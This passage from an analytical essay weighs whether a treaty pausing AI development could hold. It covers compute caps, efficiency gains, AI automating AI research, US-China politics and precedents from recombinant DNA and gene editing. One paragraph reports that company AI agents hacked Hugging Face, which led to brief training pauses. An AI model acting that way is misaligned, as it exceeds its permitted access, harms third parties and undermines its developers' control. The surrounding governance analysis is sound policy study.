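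However, the cap would not need to start falling at once. If it had taken effect in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, the permitted runs would have needed about four years of steady gains to produce a model as good as GPT-5. The treaty allows people to use existing models, so regulators who wanted only to prevent more dangerous ones could leave the cap unchanged for some time. How long depends on how capable a model must be to be dangerous, which nobody knows.

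Several proposals to cap computing power allow for the cap to be lowered over time. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2023) would let an international agency lower it to offset better algorithms. MIRI's treaty also tries to slow these improvements by banning the research that produces them. MIRI calls this ban controversial and normally a bad idea, but sees no way to do without it.

A cap might slow that research even without a ban. Developers need large experiments to find out which ideas work in large models, and some of the most valuable innovations of the past decade hardly helped small ones. Under a cap of 10^24 operations, nobody could test an idea at 10^26. Rahman assumes in his simulation that efficiency would improve by 50% a year under the treaty instead of tripling. At that rate, it would grow about fivefold in four years, and the cap would have to fall only to 2 × 10^23 to compensate.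 But the 50% is an assumption he chose after corresponding with the treaty's designers, and runs of 10^24 operations are large enough to reveal many useful improvements.

This defence has weakened because AI systems now do part of the research. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its own programs. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. OpenAI said the same month that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern.

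Writing most of the code is different from making most of the discoveries, and AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Enforcement is the greater difficulty. MIRI's plan to interview a few thousand experts works only if experts are scarce, and a model that can do their work can run as thousands of copies. Barnett accepts that research restrictions would then be far less effective, and that governments would have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them.

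Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that their treaty would be technically sufficient "if implemented today". They wanted to stop AI development before any AI could automate AI research. If a government adopted the same text in December 2026, models that already automate some of that research would remain in use, and a year's efficiency gains would have made the 10^24 cap about three times looser in effect.

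### Refusal is a different forecast

No government has imposed a pause, so nobody has tested whether people would evade one. The closest cases were brief, voluntary pauses by two companies. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic also paused some of its training. Both companies could resume whenever they liked, so they had no reason to evade the pause.

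The evidence about each workaround comes from conditions unlike those of a pause. Volunteers have trained models across the internet, but when this was legal and they could recruit in public. Researchers measured efficiency gains when thousands of people were free to look for them. These results show that the workarounds are possible, but no one yet knows how many people would use them while inspectors were trying to catch them.

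The forecast that governments would not agree to a pause has a better record. No government acted on the 2023 letter, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their proposed treaty does not exist. But this record is not evidence about whether a pause would hold once agreed. Barnett treats the two problems separately in his list of ways to lose control. He rates a state's refusal to accept inspections as reversible, and continued progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse. A government can change its policy after one bad accident, but engineers will still know the methods they have published.

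Opinion shifted in 2026, mostly within the industry. In June, Anthropic said the world should have the option of a verifiable pause, but warned that if one company stopped alone, its rivals would race ahead (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development*). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Fortune (2026).

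Governments moved less toward a pause. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China had agreed to warn each other directly of serious AI incidents and expected to exchange methods for testing models. President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The US-China dialogue includes no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)). Chinese experts quoted by Qi in the state-run Global Times saw the American debate about slowing down as another attempt to contain China.

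Bessent is a participant in these talks. When a minister says that a pause is impossible because the other side will refuse, he is partly making a forecast and partly stating his own government's refusal. Chinese officials who hear this have less reason to offer anything, so the forecast can help cause the refusal it predicts.

Fear that others would cheat also contributes to the refusal to agree to a pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a game in which both players would be better off cooperating, but each does better by cheating whatever the other does. Reliable inspections weaken the incentive to cheat, because a player who expects to be caught gains less. Believing that superintelligence would kill its makers along with everyone else also weakens it, since winning the race would then be worth nothing.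 MIRI's hopes for a treaty depend heavily on leaders coming to believe this, and Bessent's remark suggests that in September 2026 he was more afraid of losing the race.

### Two moratoria in biology

Supporters of a pause often point out that biologists have stopped promising research before. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with *recombinant DNA*, genetic material joined from different organisms. They feared, among other things, creating bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried genes from tumour viruses. No one is known to have broken the halt. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace it with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments.

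The halt lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments. It also gave scientists specific work to do, such as developing weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. Amodei thought the 2023 proposal lacked such a use for the extra time. MIRI's researchers are asking for a much longer halt and do not know how long the corresponding work on AI would take.

The second precedent is heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants can inherit. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to create babies this way until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. The declaration was a statement of principle, not a treaty, but Chinese guidelines also forbade the practice. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had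 been born from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019.

He Jiankui's experiment proves that one determined person can defeat a policy of denial. Several American scientists knew of his plans and did not raise the alarm publicly, which shows the risk of relying on whistleblowers. But scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously, and no wave of similar births followed. If the aim was to keep gene-edited births very rare, the restraint largely worked. The same record would be a failure for MIRI's treaty, because its designers believe that a single superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone.

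Both comparisons are limited because AI involves far more money. In 1974, no company was selling products made with recombinant DNA, and Genentech, the first well-known firm in the field, opened in 1976. The scientists who stopped gave up some months of work and perhaps credit for making a discovery first. Parents at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually have their embryos screened instead, so there was little demand for edited ones. According to Epoch AI, the world had AI chips with the combined computing power of about 15.7 million H100s by late 2025. At $25,000 each, that many H100s would cost nearly $400 billion, though newer chips provide the same power for less. The chips' owners bought them expecting better models, and governments also expect military advantages.

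Compliance in 1974 is therefore weak evidence that AI companies would comply. He Jiankui's breach is somewhat stronger evidence that somebody would cheat, since he had much less to gain than an AI developer would. However, a breach of an AI pause would be easier to detect. He needed only a small team, a fertility clinic and laboratory equipment that thousands of institutions own, and the public learned of the births because he wanted recognition. A developer trying to train something better than the models of 2026 would need thousands of specialised chips from a handful of factories, at least until efficiency gains reduce that number.
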